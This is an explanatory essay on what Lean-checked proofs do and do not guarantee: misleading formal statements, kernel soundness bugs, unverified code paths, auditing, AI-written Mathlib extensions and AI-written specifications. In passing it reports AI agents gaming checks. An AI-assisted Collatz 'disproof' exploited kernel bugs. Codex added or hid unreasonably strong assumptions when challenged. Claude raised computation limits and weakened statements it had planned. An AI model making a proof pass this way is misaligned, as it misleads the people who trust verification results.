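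A checked proof can establish the wrong thing even if nobody has tampered with Lean's definitions. Lean's functions return a value for every input, so log 0 is 0, and subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) used the subtraction rule to build a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, the misleading version asks for primes *p* and *q* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 instead of *p* + *q* = *n*. Setting both primes to 3 then satisfies the equation for every even *n* from 6 upwards, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20, for example, as 0. Six kernels accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 was the correct sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis checked.

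### Bugs found in programs with Lean proofs

A correct theorem about a program may cover only part of what the user runs. The best documented case is lean-zip, a compression library that Claude wrote and verified in Lean. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes asking another Claude agent to look for vulnerabilities in the library. The agent received the code without the theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up after learning that the program was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, testing more than 105 million inputs.

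The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs in places that the proofs did not cover:

- **The archive reader.** It trusted the size given in a ZIP file's header. A 156-byte file claiming to contain exabytes of data therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip.
- **Lean's runtime.** This is the software that every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, it reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* was close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the program could then write far beyond the reserved space. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

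Overall this is good evidence for verification, since compression libraries written in C have a long history of memory errors. kirancodes compares it to earlier tests of CompCert, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations.

People can disagree about which part of a product is verified. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which had verified some of the code. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) rejects that answer. Both companies have an interest in where the line between verified and unverified code is drawn, and a customer who sees only the word "verified" probably can't tell where it is.

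### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no placeholders and that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and had nothing to do with this process.

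*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean users can define new types that contain other types with parameters. If a definition never used one of these parameters, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows. The part of Lean that reads ordinary files would have rejected the expression, but a program can bypass that part and send definitions straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced a disproof that relied on the bug to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

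The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean written in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter, but the week-old version in use had a different bug, and the proof was built to exploit both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

A second kernel can catch errors that a proof assistant's own kernel misses. De Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more bugs in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda, an independent kernel, caught all of them. Lean's public test collection for kernels also includes *rec-missing-ih*, which several versions of the official kernel accepted and independently designed kernels rejected. People found these bugs by looking for them, not in a proof that somebody had believed. Two days before de Moura's report, Isabelle's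 original developer, Lawrence Paulson, had concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second kernels had not proved their worth, and he could think of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

AI has made this kind of search much more productive. Patrick Hulin found another soundness bug that July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such programs already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted. Other bugs were more serious because they could also get a false proof past tools that recheck proofs in a separate process, unless those tools also used a second kernel. Paulson points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

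A false proof can get a blue check mark without exploiting the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a short, nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct because of a bug in a function that extracts substrings. The company found the bug while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review.

Since October 2026, users have been able to recheck a Lean project with the official kernel and four others by running `lake check --paranoid`. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of the four, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche could still give a wrong answer because of a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, so Breitner also used AI to produce a Rust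 version, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bug.

Running more kernels helps only if they have different bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official one in the Collatz case because its developers had carried over that part of the design.

### What OpenAI's Lean files prove

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) covers the errors found within a day. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, and readers could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem in each one.

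A proof checked in Lean can establish something other than the theorem its paper claims. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in algebra, but its Lean file proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

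OpenAI never said that the Lean files covered every main theorem, and the Xena Project suspects that the company published before some formalizations were finished. Anyone who relies on these results has to find out which of them Lean checked, and by mid-November nobody had done this systematically. A missing formal proof doesn't make a theorem false, and the Xena Project sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

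Even if the formal theorem matches the written one, their proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* with a small example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean confirmed the claim even though the written argument was wrong.

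They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, which the company released separately from the October manuscripts. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest result in Lean needs *m* + 5 because its proof uses a slightly different infinite sum that requires one more derivative. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

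Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, and don't claim the paper's proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper. AI can also help find the differences. GPT-6 Astra identified the missing derivative in under four minutes, after the researchers told it which lemma worried them.

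### Which checks catch which failures

The Xena Project recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

People sometimes skip compiling the code. In July 2025 a Lean user announced a proof about the Yang–Mills mass gap, a famous problem in mathematical physics, with no `sorry`. Eric Wieser answered in the Zulip Chat Archive that Lean rejected the code. Compiling a large project may also need special hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He used a sandbox because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs,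 including ones that delete files.

**Listing the axioms** behind a theorem with Lean's `#print axioms` command reveals placeholders for missing proofs, even in the lemmas it depends on, and assumptions added as axioms. Most ordinary proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. Proofs that use the tactic `native_decide` also depend on an axiom for trusting the result of compiled code. But the command doesn't report hypotheses written into the theorem, so it would have missed the stale assumption in CertiGC if that proof had been written in Lean.

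**Comparing the statement with a trusted version** catches changes made while an AI was working on the proof. For the Lean tool Comparator, a person supplies a challenge file containing the theorem with a placeholder for its proof, and the AI supplies a solution file. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the permitted axioms and can add a check with nanoda. If the AI has changed the theorem or redefined addition, the two files no longer match. Somebody still has to read the challenge file to check that it states the intended theorem. OpenAI's Lean statement for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder of Comparator challenges, and a successful comparison would confirm only that the model had proved Corollary 5.4.

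**Proving small consequences** of a statement tests whether it means what was intended. For example, a correct sorting specification implies that the output is as long as the input, and anyone who tried to prove this from "the output is in order" would soon notice the missing condition. Trying specific numbers is sometimes enough. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 is a counterexample. No AI could have proved that version, because it is false. The misleading Goldbach statement is more dangerous because it is true, but evaluating it at *n* = 20 reveals the problem.

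**Good and bad examples** can test a program's specification in the same way. Correct outputs show whether it is too strict or has assumptions that no input can meet, and Sergey used them to test the Move theorem's preconditions. Incorrect outputs show whether it is too weak. In the sorting example, all three specifications would have looked fine if the programmer had tried only `[1, 3, 3]`.

Rechecking a proof guards against a faulty kernel or a program that bypasses the kernel. The tool lean4checker reruns the official kernel on the compiled files, which catches tactics that add a theorem without checking it. Catching a bug in the kernel itself requires a second kernel. According to Lean's documentation, the result is meaningful only if the formal statement has its intended meaning.

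In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny compares some of these checks on seven tiny files, all of which compile. One file contains no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the compiled proof exposed one. The other three changed definitions or types, and only reading the statement and the definitions it used could catch them.

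Honest mistakes can also escape the automatic checks. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how an AI-written website used the Xena Project's questions to check 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, although two files first needed repairs because they no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean. But AI agents that compared the files with the site's text found 13 descriptions that overstated what the files proved, and 20 other possible mismatches that were left for later.

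None of these checks detects bugs in code the theorem doesn't cover. Ordinary testing does, as it did for lean-zip and for the reserved register in Rinard's compiler. Some people also expect the checks to accept a flawed proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and take at least 48 hours to expose, even with experienced Lean programmers looking at it.

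### What an auditor has to read

Auditing is feasible because statements are usually much shorter than proofs. The table's figures for Fermat's theorem and the finite simple groups come from the Xena Project, and those for the algorithms come from Swamy. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (Liang, 2026) gives the number of changes to lean-zip.

| Project | Statement, with definitions not in the standard library | Size of the whole project |
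|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line | 13 million lines |
| lean-zip, main theorem | A few lines | About 653 merged changes over two months |
| Textbook algorithms in F* | About 5,000 lines | More than 100,000 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | More than 250,000 lines imported by the statement's file alone |

Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to state. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, can't be stated in Lean without more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the necessary concepts. An auditor would have to read those definitions even if the proof were perfect.

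Auditing a theorem takes different knowledge from writing tactics. An auditor has to know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition, and the proof assistant well enough to know that Lean's natural numbers include 0 and that 6 − 20 equals 0 in them. For software, the auditor also has to know which parts of the running system the theorem leaves out. According to the Xena Project, any mathematician competent in Lean would notice the mistake in its version of Fermat's theorem.

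The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to audit. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and 26 of them, the sporadic groups, fit no general pattern. Axiom's AI system has proved the classification in Lean, but Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so their definitions come from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the theorem would probably be false and therefore impossible to prove. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem could be weaker and still true, so the proof doesn't rule out that kind of error.

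## Who reviews and maintains proofs that no person wrote?

Axiom could state the classification of finite simple groups in Lean because an AI-written library already contained definitions of the sporadic groups. Shared libraries exist for this kind of reuse, but a correct proof can still be unsuitable for one. A lemma may repeat something already in the library, or cover only the case its author needed. Very long proofs slow compilation for everyone who uses the library. Proofs may also break when the library changes, and someone has to repair them.

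### What makes a lemma reusable

Kevin Buzzard, who is also a Mathlib maintainer, gave a small example in a discussion among Lean users. The AI prover Aristotle had proved a lemma called `finite_abs_eval_lt_of_degree_lt`, and a contributor had shortened the proof. The lemma compares two polynomials of different degree. For instance, 100*x* is larger than *x*² in absolute value only when *x* lies between −100 and 100. Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, argued that the lemma should follow from a more general one. Roughly, the two statements are:

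- **Before:** If *P* and *Q* are polynomials and *P* has the lower degree, then |*P*(*x*)| > |*Q*(*x*)| only on a bounded set.
- **After:** If *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) tends to 0 as |*x*| grows, then |*f*(*x*)| > |*g*(*x*)| only on a bounded set.

The general version is also easier to prove. If *f*/*g* tends to 0, it is eventually smaller than 1, and from then on *f* is smaller than *g*. The polynomial lemma follows, because the ratio of a lower-degree polynomial to a higher-degree one tends to 0. The general version also covers logarithms and square roots, which would otherwise need their own proofs. Aristotle's version was a single 30-line argument about polynomials, and shortening it did not make it more general.

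The lemma's name, at least, follows Mathlib's convention of giving the conclusion first and the assumption after "of", so that people can guess names when they search. Definitions need even more care than lemmas. Each should come with an API, a set of lemmas that lets later proofs use the definition without relying on its internal details. If a definition is too narrow, the next user has to write a broader one, prove how the two are related, and transfer every useful theorem to it.

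### How Lean users received the Gauss code

Lean users raised most of these problems within two weeks after Math, Inc. released its formal proof of the strong Prime Number Theorem in September 2025. In the discussion that Poiroux opened for the company, Matthew Ballard remarked on the "monster proof bodies". David Renshaw ran a program that tries to replace each proof step with one existing lemma. He found that one of Gauss's lemmas duplicated another in the same project, and that two more followed trivially from existing lemmas.

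Filippo Nuccio searched the project for the words `structure` and `class`, which Lean programmers use to group related data and assumptions under one concept, and found neither. He would have expected a human team to invent such concepts in a project this large. Wrenna Robson was impressed that Gauss could do the work at all, but called the abstraction and API design "bad to the point of being nearly useless". Alfredo Moreira-Rosa blamed the instructions. In his experience, coding agents write flat code by default and better-organized code when told the project's standards.

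Updating the project to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib caused an error in one of its files. Kim Morrison wanted to see whether Gauss could handle the update, and considered this kind of repair essential for any AI system that is to take part in the wider Lean community.

### Mathlib's review queue and its rules on AI

People contribute to Mathlib through pull requests, proposed changes that others review before they enter the library. Anyone can comment on one, but only maintainers can give final approval. The *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* (2024) listed 1,065 open pull requests on 16 September 2024. A year later there were just under 2,000, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*.

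Many open pull requests are unfinished or waiting for their authors, so the number that need a reviewer is much smaller. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a roadmap in which the Mathlib Initiative puts the backlog at roughly 300 and the median wait at around two weeks, and calls this queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth. But Michael Rothgang, another participant in the discussion with Buzzard, thought in February 2026 that reviewing had improved and that the bottleneck was now cleaning up nearly finished code and splitting it into good pull requests.

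Mathlib allows AI use, but the Lean community asks contributors to explain which tools they used and how, because AI and people make different mistakes. Contributors must also understand and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. According to the community's guide, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin" as of March 2026, and meeting them requires being able to write Lean by hand. The guide also warns that pull requests from people who don't want to learn this will take maintainers more effort than they are worth. In the separate Prime Number Theorem project, Tao (2026) argued in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* that disclosure would also let people tell human from AI code in future training data.

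An exchange that same winter shows why maintainers worry about their time. In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (2026) described to Mathlib users 28,800 lines of Lean that a swarm of Claude agents had written under his direction. The mathematician David Loeffler found that many of the suggested results were already in Mathlib. The Jacobi theta transformation law, a well-known identity, was stated in a definition but not proved. Another definition had `True` where the identity should have been. Paris replied that the project had 981 proved theorems and lemmas, and that about 240 statements were deliberately unproved, some for the agents to work on later and others as assumptions. He wasn't asking for a review, but Loeffler had already spent time finding out what the files contained.

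Johan Commelin, a Mathlib maintainer speaking for himself, said that AI-generated code was too easy to generate and that it wasn't clear why people should spend time reviewing it. AI output tends to look polished whether or not it is, so he wanted other projects to rely on it for a while before Mathlib considered adopting it.

AI could also do some of the reviewing. After another user suggested giving AI the more mechanical checks, Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, pointed to a tool for this. Xie and colleagues tested whether agents could judge if a pull request was ready for Mathlib. They used 1,000 examples that all compiled, half of which were versions that people later revised or never accepted. Codex with GPT-5.4 judged 92% of the accepted versions correctly but only 12% of the others. Its average of 52% is about as good as guessing, and because it approved nearly everything, it would save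 maintainers no work. The test may be somewhat unfair, because authors also abandon pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code, and newer models might do better.

### What agents can fix after a review

The most detailed study of AI refactoring is *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026). Ilin and Nugent gave Claude Code a textbook proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in geometry, and the theorem's statement in Lean. Claude Code produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine working days. One of the researchers, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing it as library code. Claude and Codex worked through the resulting checklist for about two weeks, and the same expert reviewed the proof again.

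The agents handled specific requests well. Several theorems about short exact sequences, which describe how one algebraic object is built from two others, assumed that the sequence came from a particular construction. The reviewer pointed out that the theorems held for every short exact sequence, and the agents removed the assumption. In other places Claude had planned to prove *x* = *y* but proved only "if *x* = 0 then *y* = 0" because the main proof needed nothing more. The agents restored the stronger statements, even where this meant changing a lot of other code. But when the reviewer asked them to look for similar improvements, they found almost none.

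Definitions hardly improved. The reviewer considered only one of the agents' 62 definitions well designed. It extended Mathlib's existing construction for open sets to closed sets, so the agents had a good model to copy. One of the others, `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, was equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and had nothing to do with most of the concepts in its name. Another just gave a name to an inequality between a number and a dimension. Hiding an inequality behind a name can make the tactic `simp` fail, because its steps depend on the form of the goal.

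Moreira-Rosa was partly right that better instructions would help. When the reviewer asked for an API for the dimension of a space, the agents produced one close to Mathlib's standard. The same request for cohomology, a much harder concept, led to a file of almost 800 lines. The agents added another specialized lemma whenever a later proof needed one, whereas a person would have looked for a few general properties. Later files became cleaner.

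Slow compilation was easier to deal with. Lean stops checking a proof when it exceeds a limit on computation, and Claude at first raised the limit, at one point to 64 times the project's final value. When a researcher told it to keep to the default, the number of placeholders rose from 3 to 24. Claude then got the proofs working again, partly by splitting long ones into named lemmas. In the final cleanup, an automatic loop that rewarded shorter code removed redundancy but did not improve the project's definitions.

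This evidence comes from one project, which used models from spring 2026 and a reviewer who was also an author. Still, it fits what happened with sphere packing, where cleaning up Gauss's code was harder than generating it. AI tools can shorten proofs, but they have more trouble with changes that help only when someone else wants to build on the result.

### The case for a library nobody reads

In February 2026 Buzzard asked other Lean users what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a large, messy extension of Mathlib, which he called "sloplib". He had no coherent argument against building it, though he wasn't proposing to do so. AI systems were solving Erdős problems in Lean, but they could not attempt much of modern number theory because Mathlib lacked the definitions to state the questions. He guessed that fewer than 1,000 definitions would be enough for the big new theorems in every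 field. Adding them to Mathlib would take several years, while a messy library might take months. If a proof breaks, an agent can repair it or write another, so it may not matter whether anyone can read it.

This argument is stronger than it may sound because, once a proof assistant's kernel has accepted a lemma, later proofs use only its statement. Replacing a clumsy proof of the lemma with an elegant one doesn't affect them. Changing a definition, however, can change the meaning of every theorem that mentions it.

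Several replies were about the drawbacks of AI-written code. Joseph Myers suspected that it was ten times too long at every layer, so that a proof with *n* layers would be 10ⁿ times as long as necessary. Rémy Degenne asked whether AI systems could still prove theorems if they had to work with careless AI-written definitions instead of Mathlib's. Shreyas Srinivas had recently failed to get Codex to formalize a famous theorem about distributed computing. It added unreasonably strong assumptions to lemmas, and when he objected, it moved them elsewhere or changed the definitions.

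Alex Kontorovich was more optimistic. He expected specialized agents to shorten proofs, find better abstractions and rename things until the library was as good as Mathlib. He also relayed Christian Szegedy's argument that a wrong definition will eventually cause trouble in later theorems, and that AI will then correct it, as mathematicians do.

Lean developers have worked on several versions of this idea. Morrison and Commelin planned the most permissive one, "merely-true", in late 2025, but had not launched it when Buzzard asked his question. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, quotes the proposal in full. There would be no human review, and at each upgrade the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and leave agents to restore it. Lean Pool, an archive of separate projects, relies on automatic style checks and AI judgement.

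Tau Ceti, which launched in July 2026 according to the Lean FRO, is more ambitious. People write the roadmaps and review criteria, and AI agents write, review and repair all the Lean code. An automatic process checks every hour for a recent version of Mathlib to update to, and agents fix whatever the update breaks. The Tau Ceti library follows Mathlib's design decisions but never submits code to Mathlib, although Mathlib's contributors may adapt Tau Ceti's code. This takes some pressure off Mathlib's reviewers and gives AI-written code the trial in other projects that Commelin wanted.

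### Can people build on AI-written proofs?

By September 2026, Buzzard had seen Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* he concludes that AI formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". The proof is good evidence for this, because Claude's agents built thousands of theorems on definitions and lemmas by other agents. That answers much of Degenne's question. The proof also rules out a literal reading of Myers's estimate, under which just eight layers would have made it 100 million times too long. Axiom's use of the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti is even better evidence, because a separate project built on the AI's definitions.

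The Fermat agents were all working toward the same theorem, and they finished within eleven days. Anthropic notes that the proof establishes deep results such as Mazur's and Ribet's theorems only in the special cases it needs. A number theorist who needs Mazur's theorem in general would have to extend Claude's work or start again. The proof also contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to individual files, roughly 18 for every main theorem. Other projects can build on the main theorems where the special cases suit them, but the proof isn't the general-purpose library that Mathlib's maintainers are trying to write.

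Agents also don't always correct bad definitions in the way Szegedy expected. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out the last condition of a textbook definition of a proof system. The condition restricts which variables a rule may use. The omission caused trouble, as Szegedy predicted, when a later agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the condition. That agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. More generally, agents that inherited a wrong statement tended to work around it, and a human expert had to find and correct the source.

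The case for regenerating proofs is strong when the statement is settled and its definitions are good. Readable tactics matter less in those cases, at least for keeping a library working. Of the seven tasks, maintaining proofs is becoming less scarce as a skill because agents can do most routine repairs. Choosing definitions is becoming scarcer, as is the part of auditing that involves judging the definitions other people and AI choose. AI produces far more definitions than before, each can affect everything built on it, and few people can yet tell which ones will be useful later. Rothgang, who formalizes differential geometry, already considered finding the right definitions the hardest part of the work.

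## Can AI take over writing specifications as well?

Many people expect human skill to move from proving theorems to stating them. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once AI does the proving, the challenge will be to define the specification correctly, which takes expertise but far less time than writing a proof by hand. He also expects AI to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable. Organizers of a Dagstuhl seminar call the skill "specification engineering" and expect it to become essential for software engineers.

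Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois went further in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (September 2025), writing that Claude Code "points to a world where experts aren't necessary". He had asked it to formalize a 2009 paper he co-wrote about concurrent programs. Claude wrote a plan, and Dodds directed the work step by step, writing almost no Lean himself. When he wrote the essay, they were about halfway through the plan and had 2,535 lines of Lean. Claude had chosen definitions as well as proved theorems, and under close supervision it had replaced a central data type that had made an important theorem false.

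But Dodds thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Claude occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. Lean reported no error, and Dodds had to rely on his own experience to find the mistake. He estimated that definitions made up more than 60% of the code, and he trusted them less than definitions written by an expert. His prediction about proving has held up well, but his experiment gave little reason to expect that experts would soon be unnecessary for writing definitions and specifications.

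In case reports, experts often chose to write the specifications themselves, so these reports can't settle whether AI could write them. For example, in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used AI for some of the proofs about cryptographic code but designed the specifications by hand. Benchmarks test AI's ability more directly.

### The CLEVER benchmark

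Most benchmarks of verified code generation supply the specification and ask only for a program and a proof. Two Lean benchmarks also ask for the specification. *VERINA* (2025), which has 189 tasks, grades specifications mainly with tests. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) was designed to check them more strictly. For each of its 161 small programming problems, a person wrote a reference specification in Lean, which took about 25 minutes on average, and colleagues spent another 15 minutes reviewing it.

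The model being tested first writes its own specification *P* from a description in ordinary language, without seeing the reference *Q*. It then has to prove that the two are equivalent:

∀*f*, (∀*x*, *P*(*f*, *x*)) ↔ (∀*x*, *Q*(*f*, *x*))

This means a program *f* meets *P* on every input exactly when it meets *Q* on every input. Finally, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed all these steps for only one of the 161 problems, with ten minutes for each.

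Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with three agents. The table counts a problem as a success if any of an agent's runs succeeded. Claude Code had up to three runs per problem and the others had two.

| Agent | Valid, all problems | Proved equivalent, all problems | Valid, sound references only | Proved equivalent, sound references only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
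| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 159 of 161 | 67 of 161 | 78 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 150 of 161 | 60 of 161 | 73 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 of 161 | 46 of 161 | 63 of 80 | 44 of 80 |

When an agent couldn't prove the equivalence, it had to explain why. Its own specification might be wrong, the reference might be wrong, or both might be reasonable readings of the description. A specification counted as valid if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference, concluded that only the reference was wrong, or concluded that both were reasonable readings.

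The reference turned out to be flawed in 80 of the 161 problems. Thakur and colleagues reviewed these findings one by one and accepted them all. One of the flawed problems asks for a program that answers "true" exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most *w*. The specification printed in the CLEVER paper has four conditions:

- If the answer is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the answer is true, the sum is at most *w*.
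- If the list is not a palindrome, the answer is false.
- If the sum is more than *w*, the answer is false.

The last two conditions only restate the first two. None of them requires the answer "true", so a program that always answers "false" meets the specification.

More than half of the flawed references contained slips in Lean rather than misunderstandings of the problem. In 15 problems, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". No program can meet the condition "the input is valid and the output is correct" when the input is invalid. Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the description or used the wrong formula. Claude Code still verified programs against 34 of the flawed references, so a finished proof is weak evidence that the specification was right.

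Claude Code also did well on full verification. Of the 78 problems with a sound reference specification and no other defect, it wrote and verified a program for 70, and Codex did so for 72. Four of CLEVER's 161 problems were impossible as set, including one that would have required a proof of the Collatz conjecture. For 151 of the other 157, or 96%, Claude Code produced a valid specification of its own and a verified program. Under CLEVER's original rules, which require a proof that the specification is equivalent to the reference, it completed 59 of 161.

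The 96% depends on Claude's judgement of its own specifications. Sosso and colleagues inspected its work and found its judgements reliable, but Thakur's team confirmed only the verdicts on the references and the benchmark's other defects. The problems are short, self-contained functions, and large programs may be much harder to specify. Still, on these problems Claude appears to have written better specifications than the people who built the benchmark, which is good evidence that writing a specification doesn't have to remain a human task.

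### lf-lean: one definition of correctness for 1,276 translations

Theorem's lf-lean project, the Rocq-to-Lean translation mentioned earlier, dates from February 2026 and covered 1,276 statements from *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook. For each statement, the process was:

1. Theorem's program rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An agent writes the Lean translation.
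3. An existing tool converts the Lean code back into Rocq.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the converted code is equivalent to the original.
5. A grader checks the proof and confirms that the agent proved the required theorem without extra assumptions.

People had to define "equivalent" only once, but a careless definition would have spoiled every translation. Two data types are equivalent if there are conversions in both directions that undo each other. If the same rule applied to statements, any two true statements would be equivalent, and "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore required the parts of a statement to correspond as well. If the original builds *F*(*A*, *B*) from *A* and *B*, the translation must have the form *F*′(*A*′, *B*′), where *A*′ is equivalent to *A*, *B*′ is equivalent to *B*, and *F* and *F*′ give equivalent results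 for all equivalent inputs. Under this rule, 2 = 2 is not a translation of 1 = 1, because 2 doesn't correspond to 1.

The agents translated 1,237 statements without help. Six difficult statements held up another 33, which the agents finished after Theorem's staff spent about 15 hours solving the six by hand. The company calculated its 350-fold speedup by comparing those 15 hours with an estimate of how long the job would have taken people, apparently leaving out the time spent building rocq-dove.

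Translation between proof assistants is unusually well suited to this method. The Rocq source already has an exact meaning that a correct translation must preserve, so nobody has to work out what its author wanted. A tool could already bring Lean code into Rocq, so the agents could state and prove each equivalence in Rocq alone. To do the same for two ordinary programming languages, somebody would first have to write formal models of both.

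Theorem argues that optimization and refactoring are similar to translation, since they should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and that the same is true of much work on new features. The claim about features is less convincing, because the existing program can't specify behaviour it doesn't have yet. A perfect translation will also preserve any mistakes in the source.

### Can anything check a specification against an intention?

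A proof assistant can compare a program with a specification, or two specifications with each other, because all of them are formal. It can't compare a specification with what a person wants unless somebody first writes that down formally, and the result would be another specification that could be wrong. An ordinary-language description doesn't solve the problem because, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out, it has no formal meaning to check against and may leave out part of what the user wants. Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

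Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`. An AI could write a precise specification for either reading and a program verified against it. Both proofs would be valid, but only one of the programs would do what the person wanted.

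Sometimes the user hasn't decided what they want. Two months before his Claude experiment, Dodds published *Specifications Don't Exist* at Galois. In it, he describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they had never thought about it. He also describes several years of work at Galois on a formal specification of the PDF format. Many real PDF files break the official standard, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way. The resulting specification neither matched real PDF readers nor settled what they should do. Dodds expects easier proofs to lead quickly to verified compilers and operating system kernels, which have clear specifications. He expects verification projects to run into this problem after that, because even Claude can't tell people what to want.

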